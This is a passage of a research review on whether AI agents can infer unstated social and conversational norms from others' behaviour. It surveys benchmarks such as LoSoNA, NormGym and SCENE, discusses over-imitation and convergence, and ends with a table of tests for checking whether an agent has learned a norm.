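This doesn't show that the models couldn't find the rule, because the newcomer's instructions never mentioned one. Its instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if other agents were unwilling to engage, so a newcomer that met "No response." with friendly encouragement was following them. In a related test with group chats, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, found that telling models to use the earlier conversation as evidence helped some but not others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of those it helped, reached 84 per cent.

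### Four ways of rewriting a draft

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before it is sent. They compared four designs, each of which can run on a different model from the newcomer's.

Direct edit is the simplest method. The module reads transcripts of the other agents' conversations and edits the draft to fit the patterns in them, without ever stating a rule.

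In infer and edit, the module is warned that some agents follow a criterion and give unhelpful replies to those who don't. It reads the transcripts, summarises the criterion in a sentence or two, and then edits the draft to satisfy its own summary.

The theory-of-mind module reasons about what the other agents believe. After each debate, it takes these steps:

1. Compare the established agents' messages with the newcomer's and describe the differences.
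2. State its own best guess at the rule, and what it is still unsure about.
3. For each established agent, estimate what that agent thinks the rule is, and how strongly the agent is teaching or enforcing it.
4. Check the previous guess against the evidence, work out what was wrong with it, and write a new one.

A further step applies the new guess to later drafts.

The contrastive module relies on sanctions. It first checks whether the replies to the newcomer addressed the question at all. It then compares conversations between established agents with those in which the newcomer was refused. From this comparison it finds the smallest rule that explains the difference, and it revises the rule as evidence comes in.

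### Which rules the newcomer followed

The newcomer followed the rule most often with direct edit, at 61 per cent of the time on average. With infer and edit, the rate depended heavily on the model inside the module. It was 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. The averages for each model imply that the other two modules reached about 48 per cent between them, if every combination of module and model counts equally.

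The model mattered at least as much as the design. Across all four modules, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent, Qwen3 8B 36 per cent and GPT-5 Nano 35 per cent. The type of rule also made a large difference:

| What the rule requires | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol, emoji or set phrase | Include a tick | 61% |
| Put an invented word in a set place | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
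| Use a word at least so many times | "Correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Stay under 30 words | 32% |
| Replace a word throughout | "Drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "True" exactly twice | 17% |

Many of these failures probably occur in carrying out the rule, since counting words is hard for a language model even when it has inferred the rule correctly. Others are difficult to explain. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B began 62 per cent of its messages with "gramblix" when that was the rule, but only 2 per cent with "zorbax" when that was the rule, although the two rules differ only in the required word. Success on one rule is therefore weak evidence of a general ability.

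The figures are also somewhat uncertain. A separate table gives lower rates for individual rules, such as 55 per cent instead of 79 for the tick. It includes more than twenty rules that are not among the 48, so it probably combines different sets of runs.

The prompts made some rules harder to infer or follow. The theory-of-mind prompts tell the model to ignore differences in length, which makes it hard to discover that messages must stay under 30 words. The contrastive module's editing prompt asks for plain text with no special characters, although 16 of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. Despite this instruction, Qwen3 8B included a star symbol 79 per cent of the time, but it never included the star emoji, possibly because of the prompt.

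More elaborate reasoning about other minds barely helped. In a test with Qwen3 8B on six of the rules, Wynn and colleagues extended the theory-of-mind module to estimate what the other agents thought of the newcomer. The success rate rose from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent, while model calls after each debate rose from five to seven. Asking the model how confident it was gave 20.9 per cent, and combining the two changes gave 20.5 per cent. The standard errors were about 15 points, so these differences mean very little. Infer and edit had a success rate of 2.1 per cent on the same rules.

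### Copying habits along with the norm

A newcomer to the ward would be over-imitating if it started every request with "Right then" just because one porter does.

To test for this, Wynn and colleagues gave the established agents personal habits drawn from the same list as the rules. In one community the rule was to include a lightning symbol, and the habits were a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Leaving out a habit never led to a refusal. The researchers measured how often the newcomer copied at least one habit.

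Models that followed the true rule better also copied more habits. Many models copied a habit more often than they followed the rule. The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which take sanctions into account, over-imitated somewhat less but still did so. In the lightning community, the theory-of-mind module correctly identified the lightning symbol but also listed the star, "side" and "velmish" as required in every message. In another community, where the rule was to include a star, the contrastive module identified "velmish" instead.

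The comparison between habits and rules exaggerates the problem, because there were three habits to copy and only one rule to follow. Suppose a newcomer can't tell the habits from the rule and includes each of the four features in 40 per cent of its messages, independently of the others. It will follow the rule in 40 per cent of its messages but copy at least one habit in 78 per cent.

Copying everything was also a reasonable policy, because an unnecessary star did the newcomer no harm, while omitting a lightning symbol made it lose the whole conversation. The direct-edit module had instructions to match the patterns in the transcripts, so its copying shows only that it followed them. The written rules are better evidence of a mistake, because they describe the habits as requirements.

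To separate habits from norms, an observer needs to know who said what. If only one of two agents ever writes "velmish", using that word can't be a rule that both follow. But the theory-of-mind module received the established agents' messages without speaker labels, even though it had to estimate each agent's beliefs separately. Without those labels, it would be impossible to use partial pooling, the method Hawkins and colleagues used to separate a partner's quirks from a community's usage.

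The newcomer could also experiment. If it included the lightning symbol, left out "side" and still got an answer, it would know that "side" was optional. A newcomer that always copies all four features never sees the evidence that would correct its over-imitation.

### When copying has a cost

Children also copy unnecessary actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they copy less when doing so has a downside for them. Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models are similarly selective. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents ten much longer habits. These included opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, and setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied them would have little room left for the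 answer or the rule.

Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than 50 per cent. The fall was largest for the combinations that had over-imitated most in the earlier experiment. The researchers concluded that the models had kept copying despite the penalty.

That is a plausible explanation, but the experiment changed the transcripts as well as the burden of following the habits. A lightning symbol is harder to notice when a sonnet surrounds it. Some of the long habits, such as numbered steps, are ordinary ways to answer an exam question, so a newcomer might adopt them without thinking they were norms. A fairer test would keep the same long habits and compare newcomers with and without the word limit.

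### Stronger models

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published results for more capable models in NormGym, where the norms concern movement instead of language. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with an unstated rule, such as leaving only by the left-hand door or queueing in a zigzag. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. After each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the rule is. It then has to complete new tasks without a single breach, using its final statement of the rule:

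| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a breach |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 91% |
| Best person on each rule | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high when told the rule, so most of its failures came from failing to infer the rule. The human score covers half of the rules and counts only the best performance on each, so an average person would probably score lower.

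The models learned almost nothing from watching others comply, which is the most worrying result for an agent that learns by listening. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but it did not drop the rule until it was penalised itself. The 2017 proposal relies on the kind of evidence that the model ignored.

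Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke a rule. Training raised its success on new rules from 0 to 14 per cent, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after observing other agents.

NormGym's results on over-imitation are more favourable. The researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the rules but did worse on the two that banned using a door. On one of those two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

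The same model had already mastered the rules tested here, so it might still over-imitate on harder ones. The written beliefs also contained many invented rules. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, 43 per cent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs had no basis in the true norm, and another 29 per cent only repeated the task instructions. Claude Opus 5 still had the best score, presumably because many of its unnecessary rules didn't interfere with its tasks.

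### From symbols to directness and politeness

Arbitrary rules help show that a model has learned something new, but they reveal little about trade-offs because most of the 48 rules don't conflict with other goals. For example, a newcomer can include a lightning symbol without having to be less direct, brief or polite.

The 30-word limit is an exception, because it makes the newcomer choose between brevity and explaining its reasoning. In the table of individual rules, newcomers kept to this limit only 15 per cent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the 48 rules. They may have put too much weight on being informative, or they may never have noticed the limit, especially with the module that was told to ignore length.

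The success rates in *Reading the Room* can't be used to estimate how often a model would speak appropriately on a ward, because pragmatic norms are harder than symbols in some ways and easier in others. Politeness is harder to judge than the presence of a tick, since the right amount depends on the favour and on who is asking. But a language model has already learned many ways to make a request more polite, whereas it has not been trained to write "drendal" for "and".

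Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, came closer to pragmatic trade-offs by testing opposite norms. A model joined a group chat whose members, played by other language models, followed a hidden norm. One group might expect brief answers and another full ones. A model that always answered at length would succeed in one and fail in the other. Across the six models tested, compliance depended on which of the two norms was in force:

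| Norms compared | Compliance with the first | Compliance with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Informal or formal address | 99% | 64% |
| A substantive reply or a simple reaction | 97% | 83% |
| Full or brief answers | 91% | 82% |

The models seem to default to casual, detailed replies, and the group's example only partly changes this. This is like giving a lot of weight to an initial belief about the community, so that changing it takes a lot of evidence. A robot with the same default might address a consultant too casually even after hearing everyone else use the title "Doctor".

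Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed signs of learning from others. The more examples of the norm they had seen before their first breach, the fewer breaches they committed afterwards, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. For the four open models, the correlation was close to zero. However, an easy norm could produce the same pattern by both delaying the first breach and making later ones rarer.

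The models also responded better to plain criticism than to irony, apologising or changing course after 80 per cent of direct complaints but only 61 per cent of mocking imitations. Gemini 3 Flash played the other members and judged the results, so its blind spots may have affected these figures.

### Convergence on another speaker's style

People in conversation tend to use increasingly similar words, which linguists call convergence. A language model that does this too may appear to have learned the norms of the conversation.

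Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on everyday conversations, film dialogue and radio interviews. They replaced one speaker's lines with model replies from the sixth turn onwards. They then compared each reply with the previous turn, and did the same for the original line and a random line from elsewhere.

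One measure was the use of function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions:

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the frequencies of one type of word in the reply and in the previous turn. If pronouns make up 10 per cent of one and 6 per cent of the other, the match is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Another measure was the share of words in the reply that were new, meaning absent from the previous turn. These are some of the results for everyday conversations:

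| Source of the reply | Function-word match | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Random line | 0.50 | 79% |
| Original person | 0.54 | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 0.57 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 0.53 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 0.57 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after | 0.49 | 76% |

Instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, generally reduced convergence. In 79 per cent of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection, the models repeated significantly more of the other speaker's words than people did. The researchers also report that models often matched the length of the previous turn more closely than people did. That result is less secure because, in their tables, each of the 16 models has the same length scores for the film dialogue and the radio interviews, which is almost certainly a copying error.

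*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) later examined real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. It measured how much more often than usual a speaker used a type of word right after the other speaker had used it. In English, the average increase for function words was 6.8 percentage points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for its users. For common nouns, it was 44 points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapted to one another in two collections of human dialogue. The conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently.

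The result also depends on which linguistic feature is measured. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) reports no significant convergence in sentence complexity when one speaker was a language model, at least when both speakers were scored on the same measure. A model can therefore adopt someone's vocabulary without adopting their sentence structure.

Even strong convergence would not show that a model had inferred a norm, and sometimes the measured match doesn't reflect any adaptation. Blevins and colleagues found that models without instruction training matched people's use of quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", unusually well. One likely reason is that these models rarely used quantifiers and most turns in the conversations had none, so both counts were often zero.

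Blevins and colleagues suggest that when language models do adapt to others' style, it is because their training rewards them for continuing a document consistently, whereas people adapt partly to achieve social goals. A model trained this way would over-imitate, picking up an individual speaker's habits as readily as the group's norms.

Matching the other speaker is sometimes wrong. A nurse robot, for example, shouldn't swear back at a delirious patient. In *Know Your Place*, Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up what a speaker needs from their wording. They rewrote 500 neutral questions in Chinese to suggest different levels of power, emotion and knowledge, which gave 4,000 messages after checking. In one message, a user asks what this "biological clock" rubbish is and demands only the main point, so the appropriate reply is short but not rude.

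In that example, the model gave a textbook definition. When instructed to be submissive and concise, it said only that the biological clock was a sleep timer in the brain. All six models that Tian and colleagues tested did better with explicit instructions about the user and how to respond. They could produce the right style but often failed to infer from the user's words that it was needed.

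## Testing whether an agent has learned the norms

Suppose the robot has listened on the ward for a week, and a manager has to decide whether it is ready to talk to the nurses. Hearing it say "Could you plug me in, please?" settles very little, since it may have spoken that way when it left the factory. The manager needs to answer four separate questions:

1. Can the robot predict what people it has never heard will say?
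2. Does it speak appropriately itself?
3. Does it speak that way because of what it heard?
4. Does it stop when the norm no longer applies?

### Predicting what others will say

To test prediction, the manager can hold back some of the patients' requests and ask the robot how likely each wording is. The requests should come from patients the robot has never heard, or it could do well just by remembering individual patients' habits.

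Counting correct guesses is a poor way to test whether an agent has learned the norms. On the courteous ward in the earlier example, patients use each of the two questions about 41 per cent of the time. A robot that knew the true weights would guess right only 41 per cent of the time, and so would one that had only learned to guess "Could you plug me in?" every time. When one wording dominates, always guessing it can even score higher than a real model, as always guessing direct speech did in the board game.

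A better measure is the average of −log P(u), where P(u) is the probability the robot gave to the wording the patient then used. Lower averages are better. With natural logarithms, a robot that had learned the courteous weights would average 1.17 on this ward, and one that gave all four sentences equal probability would average 1.39. One that had wrongly settled on the brisk weights would average 2.20, so the measure penalises a confident mistake more than ignorance.

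### Choosing a reply and writing one

A robot that recognises a good reply may still fail to produce one. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with individual users' stored preferences. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one preference, one request and two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations. For example, someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation they have plenty of credit, and in the other they have only enough for the self-service urn.

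Claude Opus 5 picked suitable replies from a list for both situations in 66 per cent of pairs. When it wrote its own replies, both were suitable in only 9 per cent of pairs. In the coffee example, it picked the urn coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

The two percentages come from different scoring rules, and a list of replies reminds the model that it could set the preference aside. But Lu and colleagues also looked separately at pairs where a model had picked correctly both times. In 72 to 92 per cent of these, depending on the model, its written answers still used the preference in both situations, so a multiple-choice test cannot replace testing what the agent writes itself.

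### LoSoNA

Winiarek and colleagues designed LoSoNA to test what models write in a group with an unstated norm. Each scenario is a group chat of 20 to 34 messages. The tested model plays one of the members and must answer the last message. Thirty of the 38 scenarios contain three examples of other members following the norm, and the other eight contain two. The rest of the chat is ordinary conversation.

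There are 22 types of norm, each used in one or two scenarios. Some, such as naming a risk before agreeing to a plan, would suit a real office. Others, such as greeting bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm or never apologising for an obvious mistake, go against the way AI assistants usually talk.

In one chat, colleagues answer factual questions by pointing to a document. When someone asks for a command-line option, for instance, a colleague names the file that lists it. The chat ends with someone asking which category to use for an education stipend. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been told that a norm might be present, replied that the HR wiki had the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, without that hint, broke the norm by naming a category, though in many offices this would be the more helpful reply.

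Scenarios like these need a control, because a model could pass them if its default behavior happens to match the group's norms. In another chat, members defend anyone who is attacked, and Qwen2.5-72B passed by telling the attacker to stop, which a polite assistant might do in any group.

Winiarek and colleagues reduced this problem with a no-demonstration control. For each candidate scenario, they made a second version with the same last message but no examples of the norm, and gave it to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They dropped the scenario if the reply followed the norm. They also checked the scenarios by hand and kept those with a plausible chat, natural examples and a real choice between following the norm and breaking it.

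The control removed scenarios that were too easy for one baseline model. The eight tested models never saw the versions without demonstrations, so some of their successes may still come from default habits. A stricter test would give every model both versions and compare them:

effect of listening = compliance with demonstrations − compliance without them

### Results with four prompts

The models answered each scenario under four prompts, none of which contained the norm:

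- **Plain:** write your next message.
- **Latest message:** reply only to the latest message, and use the earlier chat to understand the situation.
- **Local style:** reply only to the latest message, and use the earlier chat to understand the tone, relationships and local habits.
- **Norm hint:** much like the local style prompt, but with the added information that the chat may contain a repeated pattern or norm.

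Each model gave three replies per scenario and prompt, for a total of 3,648. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged every reply. It saw the norm and an example of a reply that followed it and one that broke it. A model passed a scenario if at least two of its three replies followed the norm:

| Model | Plain | Latest message | Local style | Norm hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 84.2% |
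| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 44.7% | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 31.6% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 32.6% | 32.2% | 46.1% |

The hint raised the average by 13 points, but most of the gain came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The average for the other six models rose only from 30.3 to 33.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 passed one more scenario than with the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-72B passed the same number, and Mistral Medium 3.1 passed four fewer.

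The hint also made some models fail scenarios they had passed with the plain prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18 of the 24 scenarios it had previously failed and lost none, while Mistral Medium 3.1 gained two and lost five. These counts are approximate for most models because they don't quite match the scores in the table. The largest mismatch is for Qwen2.5-72B, which gained two scenarios and lost seven but had no change in its score.

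### Ability and default behaviour

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had the same evidence under every prompt. The hint didn't include the norm, so they must have been able to infer it from the chat. With the plain prompt, they usually didn't infer it or didn't act on it. The local style prompt and the norm hint give the best comparison because their wording is very similar. Asking these two models to take account of local habits helped little or not at all compared with asking them to answer the latest message. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a norm, each model got another 14 scenarios right.

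During development, Winiarek and colleagues tried telling models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies. Scores could then come close to the maximum, so the chats contain enough information to do well. The researchers left this prompt out of the main results because it tests whether a model can copy a pattern on request, and they wanted to know whether a model would follow the pattern without being told to.

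A similar gap appears in physical tasks. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 550 simulated scenes where they could reach a goal with or without breaking a social norm, for example by using a pedestrian crossing or cutting across the road. Without a hint, the models reached the goal 67.4 per cent of the time but followed the norm only 24.7 per cent of the time. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, improved compliance, and stating the rule improved it further. Models know norms like these from their training, so this experiment tests how they apply norms rather than how they learn them.

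If the problem is a model's default behaviour, a hint in its instructions may fix it. When the hint doesn't help, the results are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-72B may have failed to find the norm, found it but failed to write a suitable reply, or ignored the hint. Telling it the norm outright, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym, would help to separate these explanations.

Breaking the norm under the plain prompt was sometimes reasonable too, since that prompt doesn't include an instruction to fit in. In one chat, students respond to bad exam results with practical questions and no sympathy. When Elena reports that her mark is actually 45, not 72, Qwen2.5-72B begins with "That's rough, Elena", and the judge counts this as a breach, though Elena might not have minded the sympathy.

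Two or three examples are also modest evidence. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents would obey a norm after three examples only if each example were about seven times as likely with the norm as without it.

### How far to trust the scores

Each of the 38 scenarios is worth 2.6 percentage points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by a single scenario. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt runs from 18.4 to 50.0 per cent. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 47.4 points from the hint is much better supported, with an interval from 31.6 to 63.2 points.

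A better test needs more scenarios, because collecting more replies per scenario would add little. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.5's three replies all got the same verdict in 34 of the 38 scenarios. If each reply had an independent one-in-three chance of following the norm, the verdicts would have matched in only about 13.

The judge was probably too strict. In a sample of 100 replies, it accepted 29 and a human auditor accepted 38. They agreed on 85. Of the other 15, the judge rejected 12 and the auditor rejected three. But the judge was instructed to pass awkward or incomplete replies as long as they followed the norm, so an agent with a high score might still be tiresome to talk to.

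Gemini models screened the scenarios, judged the replies and were among the models tested. The screening may have removed scenarios that suited Gemini 3.1 Pro's default style, which would lower its score without the hint and leave it more room to improve. The judge may also have favoured replies from Gemini models. But the overall pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 rejudged the replies, and Claude Fable 5, which is not a Gemini model, gained 34 points from the hint. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be just a result of using Gemini.

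LoSoNA's chats are synthetic and in English. Each tests one norm with one reply, so they can't show whether a model would correct itself after a rebuke. Jacniacki and Bilski tested that in SCENE, where the conversation continues. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course after 84 per cent of sanctions, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so after 58 per cent.

A live conversation is harder to control, however, so testers have to check the other participants as well as the agent. An audit of SCENE found that one of the models playing the other members broke the group's own norm in 2.1 per cent of episodes. When the agent broke the norm, the group's response took the intended form only 71.6 per cent of the time.

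As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published LoSoNA scores for newer models or a reply to Winiarek and colleagues. The scenarios and their norms are public, which makes new models easy to test but also means future models may be trained on the answers.

### Changing what the agent hears

To test whether the robot learned its manners from the ward, the manager can change what it hears and see whether its speech changes too. The simplest way is to remove the demonstrations. In one comparison, Lu and colleagues did the equivalent by deleting the stored preferences for every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for using a preference where it fitted fell from 79 to 11 out of 100. The remaining 11 points came from ordinary answers that happened to match the preference.

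The manager can also swap the norm for its opposite. SCENE has seven pairs of opposite norms, such as answering bad news with dark humour in one group and with sympathy in another. The fairest way to score a model is to credit a pair only if the model follows both norms. For informal and formal address, average compliance in SCENE was 82 per cent, but models followed the formal norm only 64 per cent of the time. A model with that rate could follow both norms in at most 64 per cent of pairs.

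Li and colleagues used another way to keep agents from passing just because their default behavior happens to follow the norm. In every NormGym test, the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm, so an agent that simply takes that route always fails. The agent must also reach its goal, so it can't pass by standing still. Tests of speech need a similar rule, because a robot could otherwise pass a test of politeness by saying nothing.

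Finally, the manager can plant an irrelevant habit by having one speaker begin every request with "Right then". In the debate experiments, newcomers often copied such habits along with the norm. The robot should also hear other people make successful requests without the phrase, because otherwise it can't know that the phrase is optional.

### Changing who speaks and where

A norm may depend on the speaker's role. NormGym's tests put the newcomer in each of three social groups, and some of the norms reserve particular doors or seats for one group. On the ward, the manager could keep the same recordings but tell the robot that it is now a porter, or that it is speaking to a consultant. If its requests don't change at all, it has probably learned phrases without learning who uses them.

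Moving the robot to a new setting can test whether it keeps a norm that still applies and drops one that doesn't. Half of NormGym's tests take place in a layout the newcomer has never seen, but the norm still applies there, so they test only whether the newcomer keeps it.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models also know when to stop. They gave ten models the profiles of ten imaginary users, each with five preferences about style, such as a humorous tone, bold type or the nickname "Rambo". The models then wrote formal messages for these users, for instance to a tax official or a bank. Bold type might suit such a message, but jokes would not. Some of the results were:

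| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% |

Both columns matter because Mistral 7B made the fewest unsuitable choices of the ten models mainly by applying fewer preferences of any kind. Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors.

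Telling Gemini 3 Pro to leave out unsuitable preferences cut its rate of unsuitable use from 86 to 13 per cent and its suitable use by only 4 points. A stricter prompt helped less in *PairPref*, where GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both situations in 54 per cent of pairs, down from 71. The prompt may have helped less because *PairPref*'s situations are harder to work out than a letter to a tax official, which is obviously formal.

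Both studies supplied a single user's preferences in writing. An agent that inferred a group's norm from a few conversations might abandon it more readily, but nobody seems to have tested this with requests like the robot's.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

The checks below follow the six steps of the procedure. Each check changes only one thing in the test.

| Step | Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
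|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose criteria and a speaker model | Predictions stay poor however much the agent hears | A missing criterion or a wrong rule for combining them | Add a criterion or change the rule, then compare predictions for new speakers |
| 2. Listen and note the setting | The agent speaks the same way whether or not it has heard anyone | It relies on its default style | Remove the demonstrations |
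| 2. Listen and note the setting | It follows one norm but not the opposite one | Its default happens to match the first norm | Swap the demonstrated norm |
| 3. Assume that what others say is appropriate | It picks up one person's pet phrase | It treats every habit as a norm | Plant an irrelevant habit in one speaker |
| 3. Assume that what others say is appropriate | It gives orders to a consultant as a consultant would to a junior | It ignores who is entitled to say what | Change the speaker's role |
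| 4. Infer the weights | It is right about small favours and wrong about large ones | Several sets of weights fit what it heard | Test a request with a larger face threat |
| 5. Judge whether settings are similar | It keeps its bedside manners in an emergency | It generalises too widely | Move it to a new setting where the norm should stop |
| 5. Judge whether settings are similar | It starts from nothing on a similar ward | It generalises too narrowly | Move it to a new setting where the norm should continue |
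| 6. Choose an utterance | It picks the right reply from a list but writes a wrong one | Its default style takes over, or it can't carry out the norm | Tell it the norm and have it write the reply again |
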